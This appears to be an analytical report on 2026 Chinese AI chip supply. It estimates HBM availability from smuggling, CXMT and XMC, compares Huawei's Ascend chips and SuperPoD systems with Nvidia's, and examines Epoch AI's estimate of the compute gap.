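The best-known estimate of the amount is based on the revenue of CoAsia and Faraday, two distributors of Samsung memory that analysts suspect of supplying HBM to China in this way. Epoch AI assumed that their revenue above its usual level came from smuggled HBM, divided it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte, and assumed that Huawei received 80% of the result. It estimated that this would be enough HBM for 80,000 Ascend 950DTs in 2026. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative, and Patel and colleagues thought in September 2025 that this route had already closed,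 because the distributors' revenue had returned to normal.

The price of $15 per gigabyte is another weakness. At that price, a 24-gigabyte stack costs $360, which fits the "several hundred dollars" that a Shenzhen broker remembered paying in late 2025. The same broker now quotes about $4,000 for a stack of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3, which is 7 to 11 times as much per gigabyte, depending on the size of the stack. If the distributors' prices rose as much, the same revenue would represent about a tenth as much memory. The distributors probably charged less than the broker, so the true amount may lie between that figure and the original estimate.

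South Korean customs data give a rough check on the scale of smuggling. Officials had found about $560 million of trade violations by May 2026, a third of it involving strategic goods such as chips, according to *The Information раскрыло схему контрабанды запрещённых HBM-микросхем в Китай* (2026). Even if all the strategic goods were HBM, that would be about 500,000 stacks at $360 each, or fewer than 50,000 at $4,000. These figures include only the violations officials detected, so the real total could be much larger.

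Demand for smuggled HBM is likely to grow in 2027. Huawei has told some customers that its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, will rely largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some of them to find the memory themselves, according to SBS's *한국산 HBM 빼돌리는 중국 업자 "이건 애국"…수법은?*. SK Hynix says it has not supplied Huawei since 2020.

### CXMT's planned expansion

Wang and colleagues forecast how much of CXMT's capacity will go to HBM, in wafer starts per month at the end of each year:

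| Year-end | All DRAM | HBM | HBM share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 265,000 | 5,000 | 2% |
| 2026 | 350,000 | 30,000 | 9% |
| 2027 | 420,000 | 55,000 | 13% |
| 2028 | 500,000 | 100,000 | 20% |

The 2025 figure is based partly on CXMT's filings for its stock market listing, which show that about 99% of its revenue that year came from ordinary memory. The later figures depend on the assumption that the Chinese government will press CXMT to make more HBM.

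CXMT has little commercial reason to switch production from ordinary DRAM to HBM. Ordinary DRAM is in short supply worldwide, earns higher margins and provides more than three times as many bits per wafer as HBM. CXMT's prospectus lists no HBM project. Wang and colleagues therefore expect the switch to be slow until 2027, even though CXMT has plenty of wafers.

### What CXMT and XMC had achieved by late 2026

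CXMT plans to start limited production of HBM3E by the end of 2026, although only 20 to 30% of its output is usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, its HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*. This fits the technology part of Wang and colleagues' forecast well. They had assumed a 25% yield for HBM3 and thought CXMT might skip that generation and go straight to HBM3E.

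CXMT's customers are still testing its HBM. Alibaba's chip division T-Head and the AI chip designer Cambricon could put CXMT's HBM3E into products in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. CXMT has also sent HBM3 samples to Huawei. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research, quoted in Asianet Newsable's *China's CXMT starts HBM3E production amid US semiconductor curbs*, called CXMT's HBM capability "unproven at scale".

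Export controls on tools slow CXMT but do not stop it. American companies need licences to sell it tools for filling vias, but Tokyo Electron can still supply the etching machines that cut the vias. The controls also cover the South Korean firm Hanmi's bonding machines for HBM3. Patel and colleagues think older bonders would do the job more slowly at little extra cost, and CXMT can also use its stockpile of tools. Its packaging partners, such as Tongfu Microelectronics, face fewer restrictions.

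The evidence on volume is weaker. No Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume in late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). A CXMT line starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month would eventually produce about 600,000 good stacks a month even at a 25% yield, which is hard to reconcile with "limited production". Either CXMT has started wafers that are not yet finished, since Epoch AI allows five months from wafer start to finished chip, or the expansion is running late.

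CXMT is also building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, due by the end of 2026, with a capacity of about 30,000 units a month. That capacity matches the forecast exactly if a unit is a wafer, but if a unit is a finished stack, the plant could supply memory for fewer than 8,000 four-stack chips a month.

The other Chinese supplier is XMC, a Wuhan chipmaker that works with Huawei and the packaging firm SJSemi. It has been building an HBM line for 3,000 wafers a month since February 2024, but there is no confirmed production. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT, all of it for Huawei.

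These delays make Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026 look high. At four stacks per chip and an 80% packaging yield, making them would take 1.2 million working stacks, mostly from a company that is only beginning limited production of HBM3E.

Other estimates depend just as heavily on yield. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* forecast enough Chinese HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 chips, based on 7 million stacks, a 70% yield and eight stacks per chip. At a 25% yield, the same calculation gives about 220,000.

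### The Ascend 950PR and 950DT

Huawei has designed its chips around the shortage. The 950PR and 950DT have the same logic dies but different memory:

| Chip | Memory | Bandwidth | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | Prefill (reading the prompt) |
| Ascend 950DT | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | Decode (generating text) and training |

Prefill suits slow memory because the chip reads the weights only once for the whole prompt. For the 67-gigabyte model, the 950PR needs 42 milliseconds to read the weights and about 0.13 milliseconds of arithmetic per prompt token. Once a prompt is longer than about 310 tokens, the arithmetic takes longer than the reading. A 4,000-token prompt needs more than half a second of arithmetic, so faster memory would save almost nothing.

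In decode, a 950PR can generate at most about 24 tokens a second for any one user because it has to reread the weights, while a 950DT can reach about 60. Operators can therefore process prompts on a 950PR and pass the results to a 950DT, which saves the scarce HBM for decode.

Huawei markets both memories as its own HBM, under the names HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0, and does not disclose who makes them. Epoch AI thinks HiBL is closer to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, which CXMT makes in large quantities. It cites the low bandwidth and a purported image of the chip, in which the memory sits too far from the logic dies for HBM. The memory could also be a custom design between LPDDR and HBM. Huawei may reveal more in February 2027, when, according to すまほん!!'s *米規制で入手しにくい部品を自前で。ファーウェイ、AI用メモリー「HBM」新設計* (2026), it is due to present an HBM design of its own at a chip conference.

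Huawei will keep the split in its next generation. The 960DT will have 288 gigabytes of memory at 9.6 terabytes a second, and the 960PR will have 192 gigabytes at 2.4 terabytes a second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). The 960DT's figures match eight 12-die stacks of standard HBM3E running at nearly full speed. CXMT finds 12-die stacks the hardest to make, and its HBM3E is slower than SK Hynix's, which may explain why Huawei wants Korean memory for this chip.

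### Memory or foundry capacity

Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that SMIC could make far more Ascend dies than Huawei could find memory for. They estimated that making millions of dies would take at most 20,000 wafers a month, less than half the advanced capacity they expected SMIC to have. They noted that Beijing had asked Washington in trade talks to relax controls on HBM but had not asked for more access to TSMC or lithography machines.

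Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 without more foreign HBM. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million is higher only because half of those chips are 950PRs, which use slower memory. Patel and colleagues had considered such memory unsuitable for leading models and did not expect Huawei to use so much of it.

Other analysts, including Liang and Li, see the foundry as the main constraint. 钛媒体's *华为43%，寒武11%* argues that access to SMIC's advanced capacity, more than technology, will decide which Chinese AI chip firms succeed. It puts Huawei's share at 43% and Cambricon's at 11%. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* predicts that SMIC's capacity and yields will determine Cambricon's output and that memory will be a further obstacle.

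The 950PR supports their case. Huawei aims to make about 750,000 of them in 2026, which Tom's Hardware expects to fall short of demand. If Epoch AI is right about the chip's memory, a shortage of HBM cannot be the reason. SMIC's limited capacity is the more likely reason, although ordinary DRAM is also scarce.

Price rises suggest that memory is limiting the supply of Chinese AI chips. The price of a 950DT card rose by 20 to 50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), while the 950PR took most of a year to rise by about 30%, according to The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). The grey-market price of HBM rose roughly tenfold in a year. SMIC's average wafer price rose by only 5.7% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026).

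Wafer prices are a poor measure of scarcity, however, if officials decide who gets the wafers. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tăng gấp 5 lần sản lượng chip tiên tiến* reports that the state will coordinate the allocation of China's extra advanced output and give Huawei priority. SMIC's nearly full factories are also weak evidence for the foundry argument, because its co-chief executive attributed the surge in demand mostly to power-management, optical and other chips used alongside AI processors.

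The dispute depends largely on how many advanced wafers SMIC can process. Huawei's 2026 output, as Epoch AI estimates it, would need roughly the following, using the yields estimated earlier for SMIC and ignoring packaging losses:

Ascend 950: 1.07 million chips × 2 dies ÷ 50 working dies per wafer ≈ 43,000 wafers

Ascend 910C: 430,000 chips × 2 dies ÷ 14 working dies per wafer ≈ 61,000 wafers

Together these require about 8,700 wafers a month. If China's advanced output is just under 20,000 a month, as Nikkei reported, and Huawei gets 43% of it, Huawei receives at most 8,600, and its phone processors need some of those. Wafers would be about as scarce as memory. If SMIC instead reaches the 60,000 a month that Patel and colleagues forecast for 2026, Huawei's share is about 26,000 and wafers are plentiful. Huawei may also be using 910C dies left over from earlier years. If so, it needs only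 about 3,600 new wafers a month.

A new American rule could make wafers scarcer. Since 19 November 2026, foundries can no longer clear chips at 16 nm or below for mainland Chinese designers by transistor count alone, according to 经济观察报's *海外代工受限，谁来承接国产芯片转回订单？* (2026). Designers without an official classification must wait for a licence or use a Chinese factory. TSMC has reportedly paused such orders, although it did not respond to the newspaper's questions. Any of these orders that move to SMIC's 7 nm-class lines will compete with AI chips for capacity. Patel and colleagues had assumed that other Chinese companies would keep making phone processors at TSMC, leaving SMIC's lines free for AI chips.

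Huawei has asked 960DT customers to bring their own HBM, which would make little sense if it had no spare logic dies. This is the clearest sign that memory limits production of its best chips. A smaller designer with less capacity at SMIC may still run out of wafers before it runs out of HBM.

CXMT's expansion in 2027 will provide a better test of whether memory or foundry capacity limits chip output. If output of the 950DT and 960DT rises as CXMT delivers more HBM, while SMIC's capacity stays about the same, memory was the limit. If designers have enough HBM but still cannot fill their orders, the limit was foundry capacity. Teardowns of the 950DT could also show whether Huawei already depends on Chinese HBM or is still using Korean stacks.

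## Chinese AI chips and the systems built from them

Fifteen Chinese companies compete for SMIC's advanced wafers, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing power in Chinese-made AI chips. Cambricon, an independent designer, is probably Huawei's nearest rival. It aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, a third of Huawei's expected output, if SMIC can supply the wafers.

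Alibaba and Baidu design chips through their subsidiaries T-Head and Kunlunxin. Both parents run large cloud businesses, so the chips have a ready customer.

Moore Threads, Biren and MetaX make GPUs. Moore Threads has adapted its platform to models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It also plans a 100,000-GPU cluster with JD Cloud, according to Global Times' *Huawei unveils Ascend 960 SuperPoD as AI computing demand grows* (2026). Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* that MetaX began mass production of its C600 in May 2026 and is still designing the next generation, the C700.

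The United States put Cambricon on the Entity List in 2022 and Biren and Moore Threads in 2023, which barred them from using TSMC's advanced production lines. They now compete with Huawei for Chinese-made wafers and memory. Epoch AI expects the share of CXMT's HBM that goes to Huawei to fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028 as Huawei's rivals grow.

### The Ascend 950 against Nvidia's chips

AI chips work faster on less precise numbers. The FP8 format stores each number in 8 bits and FP4 in 4. Halving the bits at least doubles the operations a chip can do each second. Developers do most training with 16-bit and 8-bit numbers and can often run a finished model on 4-bit ones.

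Huawei's Ascend 950 performs 1 PFLOPS (a quadrillion operations a second) at FP8 and 2 PFLOPS at FP4. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 2 PFLOPS at FP8, and its B300, the best of the Blackwell generation, performs 13.5 PFLOPS at FP4.

The 950 may even do less arithmetic than the chip it replaces. The 910C cannot use FP8, so Epoch AI rates it by its 16-bit speed, and its totals imply that a 910C equals about 0.8 of an H100, compared with 0.5 for a 950. The 950's two dies, of about 400 square millimetres each, contain less logic silicon than the 910C's. But SMIC can get the logic for about 25 950s from a wafer and for only seven 910Cs, so each wafer still provides more computing power as 950s:

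Ascend 950: 25 × 0.5 ≈ 12.5 H100-equivalents per wafer

Ascend 910C: 7 × 0.8 ≈ 5.6 H100-equivalents per wafer

Epoch AI compares the 950DT, the version with faster memory, with the B300:

| | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic at FP4 | 2 PFLOPS | 13.5 PFLOPS | 6.75 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2 times |
| Price | $20,000 (assumed) | $40,000 | |
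| Arithmetic per dollar | 0.10 TFLOPS | 0.34 TFLOPS | 3.4 times |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | 0.2 GB/s | none |

The assumed price is now too low, because the memory shortage has pushed the price of a 950DT card to about $37,000. At that price, the B300 gives about six times as much arithmetic and nearly twice as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the 950DT.

Chinese companies are ordering the 950DT because they cannot legally buy a B300. Some that ordered in the past two months will not receive their chips until the second half of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年* (2026).

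The 950DT may be better at generating text than its specifications suggest. DeepSeek found that one 950DT runs inference at 30 to 40% of the speed of a B200, the B300's predecessor. Epoch AI's figures imply that the 950DT has less than a quarter of the B200's peak arithmetic but half its memory bandwidth, so DeepSeek's result falls between the two ratios. Epoch AI had expected the gap to be wider in practice than on paper because Nvidia's software is more mature. But DeepSeek wrote its own software for the Ascend, and a company with fewer skilled engineers would probably get less performance from the chip.

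### Why Huawei depends on packaging

A designer can raise a chip's performance by packing transistors more densely, making each die larger or putting more dies in one package, and the gains from these methods multiply.

Denser transistors will help Huawei little before 2030, since SMIC's expected N+4 process would increase density by only about 20%, and larger dies have poor yields. The remaining option is to combine chips in one package, as Huawei did in 2025 when it built the 910C from two 910B chips, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025).

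Huawei plans to quadruple performance between the 950 and the Ascend 970, due in 2028. If the design of the arithmetic units stays the same, the extra silicon this requires is roughly:

performance still needed after N+4: 4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 3.3 times

logic silicon per chip: 3.3 × 800 mm² ≈ 2,700 mm², or nearly seven dies the size of the 950's

Better circuit design or a faster clock would reduce this number. Even so, the package would be much larger than the 950's, and each packaging failure would waste more dies and more HBM. Nvidia will also have larger packages, since TSMC plans to increase package size from 5.5 times the largest printable die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

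China is well placed to try because foreign chip companies have sent packaging work to Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades, giving them experience and scale. But packaging does not increase the supply of wafers or memory. With the same supply, Huawei could make only half as many chips if each used twice the silicon and twice the HBM. The benefit is that a customer needs fewer chips for the same job and loses less time passing data between them.

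### How LogicFolding works

In the longer term, Huawei plans to stack logic circuits on top of each other. He Tingbo, the head of its chip business, presented the technique, LogicFolding, at a conference in May 2026. It is part of what Huawei (2026) calls the Tau Scaling Law, a programme to improve chips by shortening the time signals take to travel instead of shrinking the transistors. Huawei aims to make chips equivalent to those from a 1.4 nm process by 2031, three years after TSMC plans to mass-produce 1.4 nm chips, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026).

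An ordinary logic die has one layer of transistors with wiring above it. LogicFolding splits a circuit, such as a processor core, across two layers made on separate wafers. A signal that used to cross hundreds of micrometres of silicon can then travel a few micrometres to the other layer. According to *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?* (He, 2026), folding shortens the wires on folded paths by about 20% in a typical core and by up to 70% on some of the slowest paths.

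The solder bumps that join the layers of HBM are too large and too far apart for this. Huawei uses hybrid bonding, which joins copper directly to copper:

1. The factory finishes two wafers with copper pads set in a layer of oxide and polishes both surfaces flat.
2. A bonding machine aligns the wafers face to face and presses them together.
3. Slow heating bonds the two oxide surfaces and makes the copper pads expand until they fuse.

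The pads must be nearly as close together as the wires they connect. Otherwise, signals have to spread out sideways to reach a pad, which adds back the wire that folding was supposed to remove. Some of the most advanced commercial logic chips have connections about 10 micrometres apart. In Huawei's first folded chip they are 1.5 micrometres apart, so about 44 times as many fit into the same area. He reports that the chip has 50 million connections, of which 10 to 15% carry signals. Huawei has already made a 2027 chip with pads 1 micrometre apart and wants to reach 0.72 micrometres, the spacing of its top layer of wires, within three years.

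### What the first folded chip gained

The first folded chips are Huawei's Kirin 9050 series of phone processors. Global Times (2026) reports that they are in mass production. Only the top Mate 90 phones use them, while the cheaper models have unfolded chips, according to IT之家's *华为四代 τ 芯片首次集体亮相，余承东详解麒麟 9050 系列首发逻辑折叠技术*. So folded chips may still be scarce or expensive.

He compared the new chip with its unfolded predecessor, the Kirin 9030 Pro:

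| Part of the chip | Power at the same performance | Performance at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| AI processor (NPU) | 66% lower | 141% higher |
| Graphics processor | 58% lower | 42% higher |
| Main CPU core | 41% lower | 18% higher |

The two columns describe different settings, so a user cannot have both gains at once. The measurements are Huawei's own.

The power figures say more about voltage than about wires. A chip's power while computing depends on three things:

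power ∝ circuitry switched per cycle × voltage² × clock frequency

The main CPU core ran at 0.9 volts and 2.5 gigahertz, compared with 1.1 volts and 2.75 gigahertz in the old chip. Those two changes alone would cut power by 39%, almost the whole saving. Folding probably helped because shorter wires let the core reach the same performance at a lower voltage.

The AI processor, by contrast, saves power mostly by using more silicon and running it slowly. Its voltage fell from 0.85 to 0.55 volts and its clock frequency by 63%, which would have cut power by about 85% if nothing else had changed. Power fell by only 66% because the new processor has four large cores where the old one had one large and two small, so about twice as much circuitry switches in each cycle. In a phone, folding makes room for the extra cores. A data-centre chip could get the same saving from more dies placed side by side,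 but in either case Huawei would need more wafers from SMIC.

Huawei's density figures are also hard to compare with other published figures. Huawei reports that density rose from 155 to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, but it counts the transistors in both layers and divides by the area of one. Its figure of 155 million for the unfolded chip is also well above the 113 million that SemiAnalysis gives for the densest cells on the same SMIC process, so the two must be counting differently. Scaled down by the ratio between those two figures, Huawei's 2031 target of 400 million would be about 290 million. TSMC's N3P, which is already in production, has 224 million in a single layer.

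TechInsights' *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* finds "little new" in the idea and points to rising cost, heat and the need for better design tools. Other companies already stack logic dies. AMD, for example, places a 2 nm die on a 3 nm base. Splitting individual circuits between layers is harder and needs design software that can place transistors in three dimensions. Huawei has only begun to build such software, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Huawei outlines “τ Scaling” vision for the post-Moore semiconductor era* (2026).

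### Why a large AI die is harder to fold

A stack works only if both of its dies work. With the defect density that Epoch AI assumes for SMIC, and before counting any bonding failures, the yields are:

| Size of each die | One die | Two-die stack |
|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (Kirin phone processor) | 70% | 49% |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 35% | 12% |
| 800 mm² (near the largest printable size) | 12% | about 1% |

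Two wafers of 400 square millimetre dies would provide about 100 working dies if Huawei packaged the dies side by side. If it bonded the wafers together before cutting them into dies, it would get about 18 working stacks, or 36 dies, because the other good dies would be bonded to bad ones.

A factory could avoid much of this waste by testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones to a wafer. But He says that placing dies one at a time is accurate only to about a micrometre, which is why Huawei bonds whole wafers. Spare circuits could make some of the faulty stacks usable, as they already do for ordinary AI chips.

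Heat is also a bigger problem for an Ascend, which draws hundreds of watts compared with perhaps 10 for a phone processor, and heat from one layer has to escape through the other. He argues that designers can manage this by not placing hot circuits directly above one another. But in her own data, the Kirin's signal processor used 25% less power after folding and took up 40% less area, so its power per square millimetre rose by 24%. Huawei says it has fixed this in the 2027 chip. The folded AI, graphics and CPU blocks also exceeded the old chip's power density at full speed, which is how data centres usually want to run their chips.

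Export controls are a smaller obstacle than they are in lithography. Epoch AI lists the tools needed for stacking:

| Step | Main suppliers | Export controls |
|---|---|---|
| Etching vertical connections (TSVs) | Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | On Lam only |
| Filling them with copper | Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning wafers | DISCO, Tokyo Seimitsu | Limited |
| Bonding wafer to wafer | EV Group | No |
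| Bonding die to wafer | Besi, Applied Materials | No |
| Checking alignment and defects | KLA, Onto Innovation, Camtek | No |

The last column describes the type of tool, but American suppliers still need a licence to sell to a company on the Entity List, such as Huawei. China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. The Chinese toolmaker Naura introduced its own hybrid bonder in March 2026, and YMTC already uses hybrid bonding to make flash memory, which runs cooler than logic chips and tolerates more defects.

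The controls matter more for a third layer. Two wafers can connect face to face, but a third has to connect through the silicon of the wafer next to it, which requires many more TSVs. Epoch AI thinks Huawei will need three or more layers to reach its 2031 target.

Stacking could eventually help AI chips most by bringing memory closer. HBM sits around the edge of the logic die. A die that is twice as long and twice as wide has four times the area for arithmetic but only twice the edge for receiving data. Memory bonded to the top or bottom of the die could connect across its whole surface, so bandwidth would grow as fast as arithmetic. Huawei calls this system folding and expects it to help make its AI hardware more than 100 times as densely integrated by 2035.

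### CloudMatrix and the SuperPoDs

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them in scale-up domains, which it calls SuperPoDs. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said in 2025 that this lets it compete with Nvidia at the level of whole systems, according to Digital Watch's *Huawei unveils roadmap for next-generation AI super pods*.

| System | Chips | Speed of each chip's links | Full speed between all chips |
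|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 (910C) | 384 | 0.4 TB/s | Yes |
| Huawei Atlas 950 | 8,192 | 1.0 TB/s | No |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Blackwell) | 72 | 0.9 TB/s | Yes |
| Nvidia NVL72 (Rubin) | 72 | 1.8 TB/s | Yes |

Nvidia's rack has a non-blocking network, which means all 72 GPUs can send data at full speed at the same time, whichever GPU receives it. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 does the same for 384 chips across 16 racks, with slower links. Huawei says customers have installed more than 1,000 of these systems.

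The Atlas 950 connects its 8,192 chips in a hierarchy because a full-bandwidth network for that many chips would need too many switches and cables. It has 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group of 1,024 chips and eight groups in the whole system. Neighbouring chips have short, fast connections, while data for a distant chip passes through several links shared with other traffic. Each chip can send data into the network at 1 terabyte a second, but the data may cross the system more slowly. The best measure of speed across the system would be bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half can send data to the other, but Huawei does not publish it.

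Such a network suits work that software can divide so that most communication stays between neighbouring chips. One example is running a mixture-of-experts model, which consists of many smaller neural networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Operators can make up for the weakness of each chip by spreading the experts over many chips, so that each holds only a few. The messages between chips are frequent but tiny, so link speed matters less than how quickly each chip can send and receive them. The network is poorly suited to jobs in which distant chips keep exchanging large blocks of data.

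Google's system, which connects 9,216 of its own AI chips, is some evidence that networks of this kind can work. Its speed also depends on where the data has to go, although its layout differs from Huawei's. Google has had years to adapt its software to that system, while Huawei has only begun adapting its software to its own.

Huawei's claims about its gains are hard to reconcile. In Huawei's *Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation* (2026), the company says that communication takes up more than 40% of training time in a cluster of 100,000 chips built from ordinary 8-chip servers. It also says that building the cluster from SuperPoDs of about 4,000 chips would raise utilisation, the share of peak arithmetic that does useful work, 2.75 times. If communication took 40% of the time, removing all of it would speed up training by only 1.67 times:

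1 ÷ (1 − 0.40) ≈ 1.67

The 2.75-fold gain comes from a simulation, and it would require communication to take up at least 64% of the time, or another improvement as well. Another Huawei executive gave a more plausible figure at the same event, a rise in utilisation from 20% to 35%, according to 李 (2026), in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*. No published results from a large training run support either figure.

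### What large systems cost

Large systems use a lot of space and power. An Atlas 950 performs about 16 EFLOPS at FP4 (1 EFLOPS is 1,000 PFLOPS), as much as 17 of Nvidia's Blackwell racks, but its chips fill 128 racks, not counting the network racks.

Links between racks are usually optical, because copper cables work only over short distances at these speeds. The optical modules that convert signals between electricity and light use power and are a common point of failure. Huawei's next system, the Atlas 960E, puts the optical parts next to the chips, so electrical signals travel a few centimetres instead of about a metre. For 4,096 chips, it replaces 48,000 ordinary modules with 5,500 larger units and saves more than 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip. The optical links in a conventional system of this size would therefore use more than that. Huawei also expects the new system to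 run twice as long between faults.

The chips for one full Atlas 950 would cost about 2 billion yuan ($300 million) at the 950DT's current price. Few customers will buy one at that price, and early installations are smaller. The first 950DT data centre for foreign customers, on China's southern coast, cost 1 billion yuan in total, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), so it can have at most about 4,000 of the chips.

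Huawei says that the Atlas 950 is in large-scale commercial use, but this does not yet include the version for training, which uses the 950DT chip. Xu said recently that these SuperPoDs were still in testing and would ship in volume at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網. The systems already in use are therefore probably built from the 950PR, which has slower memory.

### The Ascend roadmap after September 2026

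Huawei brought its roadmap forward at its annual conference, Huawei Connect, in September 2026. The earlier dates and most of the specifications come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*.

| Chip | Date planned in 2025 | Latest date | FP4 arithmetic | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950DT | Q4 2026 | August 2026, on Huawei's cloud | 2 PFLOPS | 4 TB/s |
| 960DT | Q4 2027 | Q1 2027 | 4 PFLOPS | 9.6 TB/s |
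| 960PR | Q4 2027 | Q3 2027 | 8 PFLOPS | 2.4 TB/s |
| 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 | 8 PFLOPS | 14.4 TB/s |
| 980 | | 2029 | | |
| 990 | | About 2030 | | |

Epoch AI's report seems to predate these changes. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's advantage per chip to reach about 17.5 times in 2027, with Rubin at 35 PFLOPS and the 950 at 2. If the 960DT arrives in early 2027, the advantage will be about nine times instead. Epoch AI also expected the 970 to be the first Ascend to come close to the B200 of late 2024, four years later. According to 李, the 960PR will match the 970's planned FP4 speed in 2027, which would shorten that delay to about three years. The 960PR's memory is less than a third as fast as the B200's, so the shorter delay applies only to work limited by arithmetic speed, such as reading prompts.

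Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same SMIC process as the 950, so Huawei would not have to wait for a new process and could plausibly release the chip earlier. Even once the design is finished, output of the 960DT will depend largely on how much Korean HBM Huawei and its customers can get.

In 2025 Huawei planned to use it in the Atlas 960, a system with 15,488 chips and 30 EFLOPS at FP8, according to Converge Digest. The Atlas 960E, which Huawei announced in September, is smaller, with up to 4,096 chips and 8 EFLOPS. It roughly matches the Atlas 950's computing power with half as many chips. The air-cooled version is due in the second quarter of 2027 and the liquid-cooled one in the third. It is unclear whether Huawei still plans the larger system.

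Some reports suggested that LogicFolding would also arrive early. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) reported that the 970 and 980 would both have "the new Tao architecture". Huawei announced only that the Tau Scaling Law will help these chips double their performance. LogicFolding is one technique within that programme, and Huawei also applies the Tau label to the unfolded Kirin processors in its cheaper Mate 90 phones.

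A Huawei paper from July 2026 dates the first folded Ascend, the 990, to around 2030, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Expands Tau Scaling Law V2 Paper* (2026). This matches Epoch AI's date, so the 970 and 980 will most likely have a single layer of logic. Nvidia will reportedly stack logic dies made on a 1.6 nm-class process in its Feynman generation in 2028. Epoch AI calculates that Feynman would then have more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with about 137 million for an Ascend 970 made on N+4.

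## How analysts estimate the gap in AI compute

Huawei does not disclose how many AI chips it makes, and the Chinese government publishes no national figure. Analysts therefore find the scarcest part the chips need, calculate how many chips its supply allows, and multiply by the speed of each chip. Epoch AI has published the most detailed model of this kind, which starts with the supply of memory.

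### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI divides Huawei's memory supply by source and matches each source to the chips that can use it. The foreign stacks that Chinese companies stockpiled in 2024 are mostly HBM2E, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and hold 16 gigabytes each. The Ascend 910C can use them. The 950DT takes four stacks of at least 24 gigabytes, so Huawei can build it only with Chinese HBM or newer smuggled stacks. The 950PR does not need HBM.

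| Memory | Chip | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 |
| Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 | 0.79 | 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 0.505 | 121,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 0.505 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1.5 million | | 880,000 |

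With both versions of the 950 counted together, the sum is:

Ascend 950: 1.07 million chips × 0.505 ≈ 540,000

Ascend 910C: 430,000 chips × 0.79 ≈ 340,000

total: 880,000 H100-equivalents

Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips in 2026, mostly Blackwell Ultra and Rubin GPUs, with the combined computing power of 23 million H100s. The average Nvidia chip counts as 3.9 H100s and the average Huawei Ascend chip as 0.6. On these estimates, Huawei's output in H100 equivalents is 3.8% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei.

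In this model, Chinese HBM accounts for only 14% of Huawei's compute, while the 950PR and foreign HBM account for 43% each, so CXMT's delays have little effect on the 2026 total. If Huawei finished none of its 950DTs with Chinese HBM this year, it would still make 760,000 H100-equivalents, or 3.3% of Nvidia's output.

The number of 950PRs matters more, and it is a planned figure. In March, two people who knew about the plan told reporters the figure was 750,000 and that they expected full-scale shipments only in the second half of the year, according to RTHK (2026). If Huawei ships half that many, its total falls to about 690,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of Nvidia's.

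### The gap with Chinese HBM alone

The stockpile of foreign HBM should run out in 2026, so Epoch AI also models what Huawei could make if it used only Chinese HBM. Epoch starts from the SemiAnalysis forecast of CXMT's wafer output and Huawei's expected share of it, then adds a small amount from XMC.

Epoch AI treats the 30,000 HBM wafers a month forecast for 2026 as the rate reached at the end of the year, and allows five months for production. Chips finished in 2026 therefore come from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026, when CXMT was making far fewer. Together, these two assumptions cut the 2026 estimate to a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

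The 240,000 chips that remain equal about 120,000 H100s, nearly 200 times less than Nvidia's output. Epoch AI splits the gap into two factors:

gap in compute = gap in usable HBM × gap in compute per gigabyte of HBM

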